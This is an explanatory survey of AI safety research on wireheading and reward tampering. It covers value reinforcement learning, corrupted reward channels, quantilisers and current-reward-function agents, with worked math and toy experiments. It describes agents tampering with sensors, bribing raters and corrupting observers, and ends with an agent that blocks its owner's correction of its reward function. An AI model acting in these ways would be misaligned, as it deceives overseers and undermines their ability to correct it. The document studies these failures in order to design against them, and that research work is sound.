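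The inner reward r passes through a delusion function d_s, which is part of the state, and the agent receives the observed reward r̂ = d_s(r). If nobody has interfered, r̂ equals r. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, d_s turns every inner reward into 1. In the running example, the principal is a chess judge who awards 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first set, B, contains its forecasts: B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r̂ | s) is the probability of observing r̂ in that state, including the effects of any tampering. The other set, C, concerns what is valuable. C(u) is the prior probability that u is the true utility function, and C(r̂ | s) is the total prior probability of all the functions that give state s the score r̂. After receiving r̂, the agent discards every function that disagrees with it and rescales the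 rest:

C(u | s, r̂) = C(u) / C(r̂ | s) if u(s) = r̂, and 0 otherwise.

This update takes the observed reward at face value, as if it were the inner reward. The value of an action is

V(a) = Σ_{s, r̂, u} B(s | a) B(r̂ | s) C(u | s, r̂) u(s).

The formula has the same structure as Dewey's value learner, but it does not prevent wireheading, because the agent treats reward as evidence and then believes whatever that evidence seems to show. Every utility function that remains possible after the update gives the state a score of exactly r̂, so their average score is also r̂. V(a) is therefore the expected observed reward, and an agent that maximises it acts exactly like an ordinary reinforcement learner.

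Everitt and Hutter respond by restricting what the agent may do. They permit an action only if, for every state it could lead to and every possible reward,

B(r̂ | s) = C(r̂ | s).

The agent must forecast each observed reward with the same probability that the prior gives to the corresponding inner reward. They call such an action consistency-preserving. Under this constraint, the probability of a utility function after the update, averaged over the rewards the agent might observe, is

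Σ_r̂ B(r̂ | s) C(u | s, r̂) = C(u).

The terms C(r̂ | s) cancel, and exactly one reward matches each function u. This is close to Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. Substituting it into the value formula gives the main theorem:

V(a) = Σ_{s, u} B(s | a) C(u) u(s).

The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent cannot raise an action's value by falsifying that reward. It ranks its permitted actions by the states they lead to, using its prior over utility functions.

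The agent still learns from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change one's estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Tampering is like opening the door while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

For a single decision, an agent that maximised the final formula directly, without a constraint, would rank the permitted actions in the same way. Over many decisions, such an agent would never learn if it always used the same C(u). If it instead used its latest probabilities at each step, it would want its future self to share its present priorities, and so would have a reason to avoid learning, much like Armstrong's agent that refuses to ask about cake.

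### One state, two utility functions

For example, suppose the cleaning robot has thrown out a heap of newspapers. The result is worth 1 if the owner considered them trash and 0 if keepsakes. The robot's prior gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The owner comes home and rates the result.

With an honest rating, the robot has a 50% chance of seeing a 1 and concluding that newspapers are trash, and a 50% chance of seeing a 0 and concluding that they are keepsakes. The expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

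Suppose the robot can attach to the rating line a device that always sends 1. A naive robot predicts that it will receive a 1, and its update rule treats a 1 as proof that newspapers are trash, which would make the result worth 1. It therefore values the device at 1 and installs it. The constraint forbids this because, with the device in place, the forecast probability of a 1 is B(1 | s) = 1, but the prior gives C(1 | s) = 0.5.

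A robot that understands the device does not need the constraint. It knows that a 1 will arrive whether the newspapers were trash or keepsakes, so Bayes' rule gives

P(trash | 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5.

The expected value remains 0.5, and the device gains the robot nothing.

Other devices show the limits of the constraint. Suppose another heap of newspapers appears the next day, and the robot throws it out or keeps it based on what it has learned, guessing if it has learned nothing. The table shows how often the robot will treat the second heap correctly if it takes the first rating at face value, and how often if it understands the device.

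| Source of the rating | Chance of a 1 | Permitted? | Correct next day, rating taken at face value | Correct next day, device understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | 0.5 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Always 1 | 1 | No | 50% | 50% |
| Always 0 | 0 | No | 50% | 50% |
| A coin toss | 0.5 | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| The owner's rating, reversed | 0.5 | Yes | 0% | 100% |

The coin toss and the reversed rating satisfy the constraint because they produce a 1 exactly as often as the prior predicts. The constraint checks how often each reward is expected to occur, but not whether it reflects the owner's opinion. A constrained robot gains nothing by reversing the wire, but it also has no reason to avoid an action that reverses the wire as a side effect. If that happened, it would learn the opposite of the truth.

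Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that the theorem does not rule out accidental tampering, or tampering by someone else. They assume that a reward signal stays intact unless the agent deliberately interferes, and that interfering usually takes some effort, so an agent with no incentive to interfere will not do it. They also expect the agent to prefer a more informative signal, since altering a signal can never add information to it. This preference would not help in the newspaper example, because a robot that takes ratings at face value expects a coin toss to settle the question as completely as the owner would.

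Their chess example shows how bad the naive learner's choice can be. The agent can reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose the game. It assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth 1. The naive learner loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, because it would treat that reading as proof that losing was good. It values this plan at 1, against 0 for the neutral position. The constrained agent values losing at (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so it chooses the neutral position.

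Everitt and Hutter add that, in this example, the constraint also permits a sensor fixed at 0 or one that swaps 1 and −1. By their own definition, this is true in the neutral position but not after a loss. After a loss, a reward of 0 has zero probability under the prior, and swapping the signs would make a reward of 1 twice as likely as it is under the prior. The slip does not affect the theorem.

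### Finding the prior, and the experiment

The agent's reward forecasts must agree with its prior over utility functions whenever nobody has tampered with the signal. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving the prior from the forecasts, which any agent that plans with a model already has. The designers pick a few states in which they are sure the signal is accurate. In each of these states, the forecast probability of a given reward must equal the total prior probability of the utility functions that would give that reward. The designers then solve the resulting linear equations for the prior.

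In the newspaper example, one honest state is enough. If the robot forecasts a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, the prior for "trash" must be 0.5. With more utility functions, several may give the same reward in one state, so the designers need more states to tell them apart.

Everitt and Hutter tested the method in a toy world with 20 states. Each state combined one of five inner states with one of four conditions of the sensor: working normally, reversing the sign of every reward, always reporting −3, or always reporting 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions. The agent could move directly to any state.

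The ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. The constrained agent first precisely recovered the prior from its forecasts in two honest states, then chose among the permitted actions. Most settings permitted only states with a normal sensor. The sign-reversing sensor usually failed the test because the prior was lopsided, whereas a reversed rating passed in the newspaper example because the odds were even.

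The experiment confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but it tests little else. The researchers chose the two honest states carefully, the list of utility functions was short and complete, and the agent did not have to learn how its actions affected the sensor.

### How much the assumptions carry

The constraint has a practical advantage over a list of forbidden actions. The designers do not have to foresee which movements of a robot's arm would damage a sensor, or find the part of a neural network that represents the sensor's condition. They only need to compare two probabilities from the agent, though the comparison is reliable only if both are correct.

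A small error in the prior can bar the robot from acting honestly. Suppose the designers set the probability of "trash" at 0.6, while the robot correctly forecasts that an honest owner will send a 1 with probability 0.5. Because these numbers differ, the robot is not allowed to ask for an honest rating. The theorem assumes that at least one permitted action exists, and here there may be none. A tolerance of 0.1 would permit the honest rating again, but it would also permit a device that sends a 1 with probability 0.7, so the robot would gain 0.2 by tampering. Everitt and Hutter leave open how sensitive their results are to such approximations.

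The constraint also applies to every state that an action could lead to. If driving across the room carries a one-in-a-million risk of jamming the rating line at 1, the robot is not allowed to do it. Almost every action in the physical world carries some such risk, so a strict version of the rule could leave a robot with nothing useful to do.

Everitt and Hutter ask whether the rule could apply on average over the possible states instead. In their one-decision setting, the averaged rule would still give the theorem's formula for the value of an action, because that value is the expected observed reward. The risk of a jam would change the average probability of a 1 from 0.5 to 0.5000005, which is within even a very small tolerance. A deliberate plan to jam the line would still raise that probability to 1.

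The alternative is to give the agent an explicit model of tampering, as in the example of the robot that understood the device. The designers would have to specify the probability of each observed reward, given the state and the inner reward. The agent could then maximise expected inner reward directly. Everitt and Hutter think this would probably solve the problem, but fear the model would be too hard to specify in most settings.

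Suppose that model is wrong, and the robot believes that the device passes on the owner's honest rating. If it uses this belief both to forecast the rating and to interpret it, it expects a 1 with probability 0.5 and sees no advantage in the device. The only harm is that it will learn the wrong lesson if it happens to use the device. The robot becomes tempted to use the device if it later discovers that the device always sends a 1 and corrects its forecast, but still interprets the rating as the owner's opinion. It then has the same mismatched beliefs as the naive learner. This could easily happen to a robot that updates its forecasts from experience while its designers fix the rule for interpreting rewards.

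The same problem arises when the evidence is not a number. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers what people want by watching what they do, and in one form of apprenticeship learning, it asks them what to do. Everitt and Hutter show that both fit their framework, with a person's action or recommendation in place of the reward, and that both carry the same risk. A robot could arrange to see its owner throw out a newspaper, or feed itself a recording of the owner doing so. Everitt and Hutter expect their constraint could extend to these methods, but they do not prove it.

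The list of possible utility functions also matters. If it includes "whatever the sensor reports is good", every reward the agent receives will be consistent with that function, whether or not anyone has tampered with the sensor. The constraint cannot remove this function, because an agent with this goal values the altered sensor for its own sake. Everitt and Hutter suggest leaving such functions off the list, or giving them so little prior probability that they never outweigh the rest. Work from 2017 describes false readings that no prior can identify, however carefully it is chosen.

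## Corrupt reward channels and feedback from other states, 2017

Value reinforcement learning compares an agent's forecasts with its prior, which doesn't help when a false reward reading looks exactly like a true one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked when an agent can't tell the two apart and what extra information would let it do so. Their model covers any error in the reward, whether or not the agent caused it. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

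The model adds one element to a Markov decision process. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s, much like the delusion function in value reinforcement learning, turns it into the observed reward:

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)).

In the shower, C_s always returns 1. The agent observes its state s and the reward R̂(s), but never the true reward R(s). It is given only a class of possible worlds, each with its own transitions, true rewards and corruption functions, and has to act well without being told which one is real.

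Regret measures how well it acts. Let G_t(μ, π) be the total true reward that policy π can expect in world μ over t steps. The regret of π is the gap between that total and the best total possible in the same world:

Reg(μ, π, t) = max_π′ G_t(μ, π′) − G_t(μ, π).

If the true reward is 0.8 per step for baking cakes and 0 for showering, a robot that spends ten steps in the shower has a regret of 8. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret it could have in any world in the class.

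### Two worlds that look the same

Everitt and colleagues first prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the class of environments contains every true reward function and every corruption function, then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world μ with a mirror world μ⁻, in which the true reward of every state is 1 − R(s). The mirror world's corruption function is C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x), which flips the reward back before corrupting it. Both worlds therefore produce the same observed rewards, so a policy behaves identically in both. The two true rewards add up to 1 at every step, so if the policy earns G in μ over t steps, it earns t − G in μ⁻.

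Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in μ. The policy's regret in μ is M − G. The best total in the mirror world is t − m, so the policy's regret there is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Since M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in μ, applying the argument to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

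Suppose the robot can spend each of ten steps either in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or baking cakes, where it observes 0. The observed rewards are either both correct or both reversed. If the robot spends k steps in the shower, its total true reward is k if they are correct and 10 − k if they are reversed. The best possible total is 10 in either case, so splitting its time equally guarantees a regret of 5, and any other split risks more.

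The problem gets worse as more states show the same observed reward. If ten states show the same observed reward and only one has any true reward, every policy spends at most a tenth of its time in at least one of them, and that one could be the state with the true reward. No policy can therefore guarantee more than a tenth of the best possible total.

The theorem holds for every policy, so it also covers an agent that treats the signal only as evidence of the true reward. By Bayes' rule, the agent's odds between two worlds change only if its observations are more probable in one of them. A world and its mirror image make every observation equally probable, so the agent's odds between them stay as its designers set them, however many steps it takes. Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because a class with every possible corruption function leaves no connection between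 the observed reward and the true one. They take it as a reason to specify the connection exactly.

### Two corrupt states are enough

They therefore assume that the designers know the reward is not corrupt in some states, such as those in which the robot is back in the lab, and that at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt. They also considered assuming instead that the observed reward is always close to the true reward, but all their examples violate that assumption. In the shower state, for instance, the observed reward can be 1 when the true reward is 0.

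They also assume an easy world, in which the agent can reach any state from any other and stay there, and high rewards are common. At least half the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least 90% have 0.1 or more, and so on. Under these assumptions they compare an agent that maximises expected observed reward with a value learner, which maximises expected true reward.

Both agents can fail almost completely. In some classes of worlds with n risky states, of which as few as two are corrupt, the worst-case regret of either agent approaches 1 − 1/n per step. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

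A case with five states, showing rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, illustrates why. After visiting them all, the evidence-using agent concludes that the state showing 1 is probably the best and stays there. But the same readings would appear in a world where that state is truly worth 0.2 and the state showing 0.2 is truly worth 1. Only two states are corrupt in that world, so the assumptions allow it, and the agent would earn 0.2 per step there instead of 1. An agent that distrusts perfect scores might settle on the state showing 0.8, but the same construction works against it, as it does against any agent that ends up with a single favourite state.

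This is a worst case, and such an agent may do well on average over the worlds it considers likely. If faults occurred at random, they would rarely affect the one state the agent prefers. But an agent that searches for high readings tends to find states where the readings are too high. Everitt and colleagues reply that the corrupt states were exactly the ones the agent preferred in the shower example and in the boat race where an agent circled for points.

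### Asking about the shower from the kitchen

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower. If the reading there is inflated, the robot has no other reading to check it against. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled reinforcement learning, where "decoupled" means that the agent can learn the reward of one state while in another. In state s, the agent sees a randomly chosen state s′ and a report R̂_s(s′) of its reward, or a blank if s offers no information about s′. For instance, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot the shower's reward.

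The states now act as observers of one another. An observer is corrupt if any of the reports the agent receives there is false. As before, the designers trust some observers, and at most q of the rest are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward function if, for every state s′, at least one of two conditions holds:

- a trusted observer can report on s′, or
- more than 2q observers can report on s′.

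A report from one trusted observer is enough to determine a state's true reward. Without a trusted observer, a majority vote identifies it, because at most q of the reports are false and all the true reports agree.

If q = 1 and three observers report that the shower is worth 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, the true reward must be 0.2. A true reward of 1.0 would mean that two observers were corrupt, and any other value would mean that all three were. If there are only two observers and they report 0.2 and 1.0, either could be corrupt, so the agent learns only that one of the two numbers is right. Two observers are enough if they agree, but three are needed to guarantee an answer.

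The disagreement also identifies the corrupt observer. With q = 1, the agent can then trust all the others, so one report from any of them is enough for each remaining state. Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent could exclude corrupt states as it finds them and would then need slightly fewer observers than the theorem requires.

The rule relies on honest observers agreeing exactly. Two honest people might well rate the shower 0.2 and 0.25, and the agent would need some tolerance to avoid treating one of them as corrupt. The theorem also promises only that learning will finish eventually. The proof has the agent wander at random until it has received every report from every observer, and bounds the expected time by

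4D · |A|^{2D} · |S|³,

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, and D the expected time to travel between the two states furthest apart. For 100 states, four actions and a D of 10, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps. A sensible search would be much faster, but the formula shows that this is a proof of possibility and not a practical algorithm.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, with this feedback, average regret falls to zero for the agent that maximises expected true reward, which failed when it had only its own readings. Their result does not cover an agent that maximises whatever its sensor shows. Such an agent could learn from the kitchen that the shower is worthless and still stay in the shower because its sensor shows a high reward there.

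### Learning from what people do

Everitt and colleagues use the condition to compare several existing ways of teaching an agent what is valuable. The table gives their conclusions.

| Method | Where reports on a state can come from | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Only the state itself | Only if nothing is corrupt |
| Inverse and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | States from which it is a few steps away | Often not |
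| Learning values from stories | Anywhere the agent can hear a story | Yes, if stories are widely available |
| Occasional careful evaluation by a person | Trusted states, such as the lab | Yes |

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches an expert who knows the true reward, then infers which rewards would explain the expert's choices. If the expert goes left when it could have gone right, the states on the left are probably at least as good as those on the right. The feedback is decoupled because the agent learns about states it is not in, but it learns only about states the expert could soon reach. In the cooperative version, the person and the agent act in the same world and try to maximise the same reward, which only the person knows at the start.

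An agent can misread the expert in either version. The expert may make the same mistake every time. For example, an owner who is always late for work may step over the newspapers on the floor each morning, and a robot watching may conclude that they belong there. The agent's sensors may also fail in a particular place, so that it sees the expert do something they did not do.

Researchers had disagreed about whether the second problem amounts to wireheading. Some argued that a cooperative agent uses its senses only as evidence and so has no incentive to corrupt them. Others argued that it observes only the person's actions, which depend on the true reward, and so is just as vulnerable to wireheading as an ordinary reinforcement learner. Everitt and colleagues constructed a case to show that a cooperative agent can at least be fooled.

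The example has two rooms. The agent can go to either room at any time, or it can wait. If it waits in the second room, the person's action influences where they end up. Each time the agent waits there, it sees the person try to stay, but half the time they end up in the first room. The person may prefer the second room but manage to stay only half the time. Or the person may prefer the first room and manage to get there only half the time, while the agent's senses misreport the attempt. Both explanations predict the same observations, and the agent can't learn which is right in the first room, because the person's action has no effect there. If the agent considers faulty senses less likely, it stays in the second room for good, and if the person wanted the first room, the agent's regret is as high as possible.

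This case is far more contrived than a short-circuit in a shower, and Everitt and colleagues accept that cooperative agents may therefore be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learners. It still refutes the claim that treating signals as evidence is enough protection. The agent had no second state from which to check the signal.

Stories and evaluations also have weaknesses. An agent that learns from stories could find a state where it hears only stories about its own greatness. The condition also counts the places where an agent can hear a story rather than the people who wrote it, so a thousand libraries with the same mistaken book count as a thousand sources, even though they are no more reliable than one. Everitt and colleagues intend the condition for sensory faults, which depend on where the agent is, and say that biased people and badly chosen stories probably need different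 assumptions. They expect an agent that combines several kinds of evidence to be the safest.

### Choosing at random among good options

When an agent's only feedback is its own observed reward, Everitt and colleagues turn to quantilisation, an idea from Jessica Taylor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem using the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market, which maximises its winnings even if that causes a crash. A quantiliser chooses at random among the options that score well, rather than always taking the one with the highest score.

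In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. Suppose none of the n states is trusted, at most q are corrupt, and high rewards are as common as before. At least (1 − δ)n states then have a true reward of δ or more, so the chance of picking a corrupt state is at most q / ((1 − δ)n). The agent can therefore expect a true reward per step of at least

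δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ)n)).

A higher δ means better states but fewer of them, which makes a corrupt pick more likely. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/n), and the average regret is then at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06, whereas the regret of the two maximising agents could be close to 1. The bound rises to 0.19 if 1% of the states are corrupt and to 0.53 if 10% are.

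Choosing actions at random does not give the same protection. Suppose one action leads to an honest state worth slightly less than 1, while 99 others lead to a corrupt state that shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0. An agent that sometimes acts at random will nearly always reach the corrupt state. The quantiliser picks at random between the two states rather than among the hundred actions, so it has an even chance of reaching the honest one. Everitt and colleagues also define a version for worlds where an agent cannot earn reward by staying put. It picks among policies that get their reward from different states, but they say it is impractical because it needs so much data, memory and computation.

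They tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps per run. One comparison agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Another, softmax, picked actions at random but favoured those with higher estimates. The table shows the average true reward per step.

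| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning observed a reward of about 0.92 per step in every setting but earned almost no true reward, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With four goals, the quantilisers observed about the same reward and earned a true reward of between 0.67 and 0.77 on average. Their true reward varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39, because a quantiliser that happens to pick the corrupt tile stays there.

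With one goal, all three values of δ exclude the empty tiles and allow the goal and the corrupt tile, so by definition each quantiliser should pick the goal half the time and earn about 0.45. The quantilisers with δ at 0.5 and 0.8 did much worse, and the definition doesn't explain why. The same reasoning predicts 0.6 with two goals and 0.72 with four, which is close to the actual results. The theorem also doesn't cover this grid, because it requires at least half the states to be worth 0.5 or more, and at most four of the 25 tiles were. The experiments did not test feedback from other states, so the case for that remedy in 2017 was purely mathematical.

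*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, describes a more general form of quantilisation. The designers supply a distribution of actions they trust, meaning that the score overestimates an action drawn from it by at most c on average. The agent draws only from the best-scoring fraction f of that distribution. In the worst case, all the error lies in that fraction, so the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With c = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 if the agent draws from the top tenth and 1 if it draws from the top hundredth.

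They find this appealing because the designers can trust a class of actions without trusting any single one. But it is unclear where the trusted distribution would come from or how anyone would estimate c. A smaller f also seems to improve performance up to the point of failure, which may be sudden. A quantiliser also has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds another agent.

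Researchers also disagree about how much performance an agent loses when it optimises less strongly. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues estimate that a quantiliser would need to give up only about a fifth of the observed reward to choose among many winning strategies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues more generally that methods that weaken optimisation restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where there is nothing to exploit, and does not expect them to be worth the loss in performance.

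### An agent that can corrupt many observers

Except in the case of trusted observers, every guarantee so far depends on q being small. That assumption is reasonable when corruption is accidental, as when a shower short-circuits a sensor, but much less reasonable if the agent can create corrupt states.

Suppose the cleaning robot can put tape over its lens and there are N possible arrangements of the trash. The state also records whether the lens is taped, so there are 2N states, and the reports the robot receives in the N taped states may all be false. The voting rule then needs more than 2N observers, but only 2N states exist, so one strip of tape is enough to defeat it. The quantiliser does little better, because its regret bound is 0.91 when half the states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues suggest that wireheading may be rare, since overriding a sensor can take a very deliberate sequence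 of actions. However, their bound depends on the number of corrupt states, not on the ways of reaching them, and a single lasting act of tampering can corrupt a great many states.

A wrong value of q also makes the agent certain of a false answer. Suppose eleven people rate the shower, and the designers assume that at most five of them are corrupt. The robot bribes six, who report 1.0, while the other five honestly report 0.2. A true value of 0.2 would require six corrupt raters, which the designers' assumption rules out, so the robot concludes that the shower is worth exactly 1.0. If the robot can foresee this effect but must still interpret the votes by the designers' rule, it has a reason to pay the bribes. The same mismatch between forecast and interpretation gives a naive value learner an incentive to wirehead.

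Tampering can also affect all the observers at once. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking it. An agent that looks for value in human preferences could be motivated to hand out the drug, since the new preferences would be easy to satisfy. Everyone who took it would sincerely give the same report, so a vote among them would not reveal the change.

A trusted observer avoids the counting problem, because one reliable evaluator in the lab is enough however many other observers the agent corrupts. But the agent must be unable to corrupt the lab, so the designers again need a barrier. It only has to protect the one place where people judge descriptions of the world, instead of every place where the robot might work.

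Designers can also change what they assume about corruption. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that true reward changes gradually from one state to the next, while corrupt readings differ sharply from those nearby. The designers supply a distance between states, and the true rewards of two states cannot differ by more than that distance. On one of their grids, a tile showing 11 sits next to a tile showing 7, although one step can change the true reward by at most 1. Their algorithm ranks the states by how badly they violate this limit and removes them one at a time until no violations remain. It then gives each removed state the lowest reward that its uncorrupted neighbours allow. The tile showing 11 is given 6, which is its true reward.

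An agent trained on the corrupt readings earned an average true reward of 48. An agent using the algorithm earned 64 without outside observers, the same as an agent trained on the true reward, but it needed about twice as many episodes to reach that level. The algorithm detects corrupt readings by looking for spikes, so it would miss the corruption if the agent raised the readings of a whole region gradually.

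Everitt and colleagues assume in their model that a state is always corrupt in the same way and that the agent always knows which state it is in. They leave open what would happen if the agent could influence the corruption, for example by building a delusion box around itself, or if the signal it uses to identify its state could also be false.

Research on attacks from outside has kept a similar limit. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies learners that repeatedly choose an action and observe a reward, while an adversary, such as someone committing click fraud, alters the rewards they see. These algorithms assume that the adversary has a total budget C for its changes, and their regret grows with C. To correct for how rarely it tries some actions, a learner may divide the observed reward by the probability of choosing that action.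 An adversary that waits until the learner tries an action with a probability of 1% can then shift the estimate by 100 for each unit by which it changes the reward. A fraudster has limited money, but an agent that can write to its own reward register has no comparable limit, so the designers would have to impose one. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL* (2020), which uses approval of actions that the agent has not taken, instead allows tampering to affect every query, as long as it affects them all equally.

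## Which tampering routes each design closes, 2018 to 2021

Voting among observers fails if an agent can corrupt most of them, so researchers returned to looking for designs that give the agent no incentive to tamper. Abram Demski divided this task into an easy problem and a hard one. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, he traces the easy problem to agents that predict the reward they will receive and act to maximise it, which gives them an incentive to hack whatever system provides the reward.

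Suppose the cleaning robot considers rewriting its reward program so that each of the three pieces of trash on the floor counts +1. An ordinary reward maximiser predicts that the rewritten program will output +3 per step, so it favours the plan. Demski's observation-utility agent instead runs its current program on the predicted future. That program counts three pieces of trash and returns −3, so the rewrite gains nothing. Dewey's utility maximiser works the same way.

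The hard problem arises when no such program exists because people set the standard of value. If the robot's goal is to satisfy its owner, it could clean the flat or persuade the owner to be satisfied with less. Demski doubts that Dewey's remedy, uncertainty about the utility function, is enough, because it is not obvious how to set up that uncertainty correctly. He also describes how an easy case can become a hard one. Suppose an AI must do whatever an imaginary, ideal human society would decide after long deliberation. If that society's deliberation would include simulating the AI, the AI's choices could influence the decision it is supposed to obey.

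Tom Everitt has matched the easy problem to reward function tampering and the hard problem to feedback tampering. In his view, input tampering, which includes the delusion box, fits neither.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Everitt and Hutter analyse each route with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of what affects what. Round nodes stand for events, squares for the agent's decisions, and diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximise. A solid arrow points from one node to another that it directly affects. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

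An action can change only what lies downstream of it, and changing a variable can benefit the agent only if one of its diamond-shaped nodes lies downstream of that variable. A variable is therefore a possible target for tampering if it lies on a path from an action to a reward. The cleaning robot has at least three such paths:

- action → trash on the floor → picture → reward
- action → tape on the lens → picture → reward
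- action → reward program → reward

The designers want the robot to use the first path. The second is input tampering and the third is reward function tampering. Each remedy in Everitt and Hutter's analysis removes an unwanted path from the diagram.

Some paths reach a reward only through the agent's own later decisions. For example, the robot might wipe its navigation camera because a clear view will help it choose where to go next. Everitt and Hutter do not count this as tampering, since the robot is only seeking better information. They also delete a dotted arrow if the information it carries could not improve the decision.

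A path in the diagram means only that an incentive may exist. For example, if the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, the agent has nothing to gain by tampering with it. A missing path rules out the incentive, but only if the diagram includes every relevant arrow. If the designer forgets that the robot can reach the reward program, the program will look safe in the diagram when it may not be.

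### Judging the future by today's reward function

To model reward function tampering, Everitt and Hutter split the situation at step t into an ordinary state S_t and a setting Θ_t, which determines how the reward function scores states. An ordinary agent maximises the expected value of

R(S_{t+1}; Θ_{t+1}) + R(S_{t+2}; Θ_{t+2}) + …,

so it can gain by changing the later settings. Their remedy, current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function), keeps today's setting throughout:

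R(S_{t+1}; Θ_t) + R(S_{t+2}; Θ_t) + ….

In the new diagram, every reward that matters to today's decision has an arrow from Θ_t and none from later settings. The agent would still benefit if Θ_t were different, but it can't change Θ_t because that setting is already in place when it acts. Overwriting the stored reward also gains the agent nothing, because it scores plans by applying the reward function to predicted states, not by reading the stored reward. Everitt and Hutter credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter the problem when he designed Gödel machines, programs that can change any part of their own code.

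The agent needs query access to the reward function, which is often feasible because the function is usually a computer program. But the program must be able to read the agent's description of the future. The cleaning robot's program reads pictures, so the robot has to supply predicted pictures. If the robot plans to tape over the lens, the predicted picture is black and the current program returns 0. Current-RF optimisation therefore protects the reward function, but not its input, from tampering.

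Designers may prefer the agent to keep its initial reward function. Everitt and Hutter say that much the same analysis applies, because such an agent would have to rely on its current memory of that function.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested the idea in a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. As in the puzzle game Baba Is You, words on the grid set the rules, and the agent can change the rules by pushing the words. At first, the rules reward the agent for bringing diamonds to the goal area, which is what the user wants. There are more rocks than diamonds, so the agent can earn more reward if it first pushes the reward word to make rocks count.

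One agent used standard reinforcement learning and quickly discovered that tampering increased its observed reward. The other used current-RF optimisation and did not tamper. It collected less observed reward than the standard agent but was much better at collecting diamonds.

A related version in Everitt and Hutter's paper has two switches in place of the words. The reward at each step is

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area),

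where Θ_diamond starts at +1 and Θ_rock at −1, and the agent can flip either by standing on it. Suppose there are three rocks and one diamond, and the goal area has room for all of them. An honest agent can earn 1 per step. An agent that flips the rock switch and brings in everything earns 4 per step, although the original rule would score the result at −2.

The current-RF agent in the experiment learned one value function for diamonds and another for rocks, and followed whichever one the current words selected. The design removed the motive to tamper but did not undo accidental changes, so an agent that pushed the reward word by accident could start collecting rocks. The agent's task was also unusually simple, because its designers had told it which parts of the grid described the reward and trained it for each possible rule. Everitt and colleagues believe that most algorithms that plan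 with a model of the world would be relatively easy to convert to this design, and that algorithms without one may be harder.

### An agent that resists correction

An agent that judges the future by its current reward function may resist attempts to change it. Suppose the agent can collect one diamond at each of six remaining steps. After the third step, the owner will change the reward function to reward only rocks, but the agent can spend its first step blocking the change.

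If the agent foresees how the new rule will affect its behaviour, it expects three diamonds if it lets the owner change the rule and five if it blocks the change. It cares only about diamonds, so it blocks the change. In the diagram, the path runs from today's action to tomorrow's reward function, then through tomorrow's action and the resulting state to a reward computed by today's function. The same path explains Omohundro's prediction that agents will protect their goals. This protection is useful against accidents and attackers, but it also hinders an owner who wants to correct a mistake.

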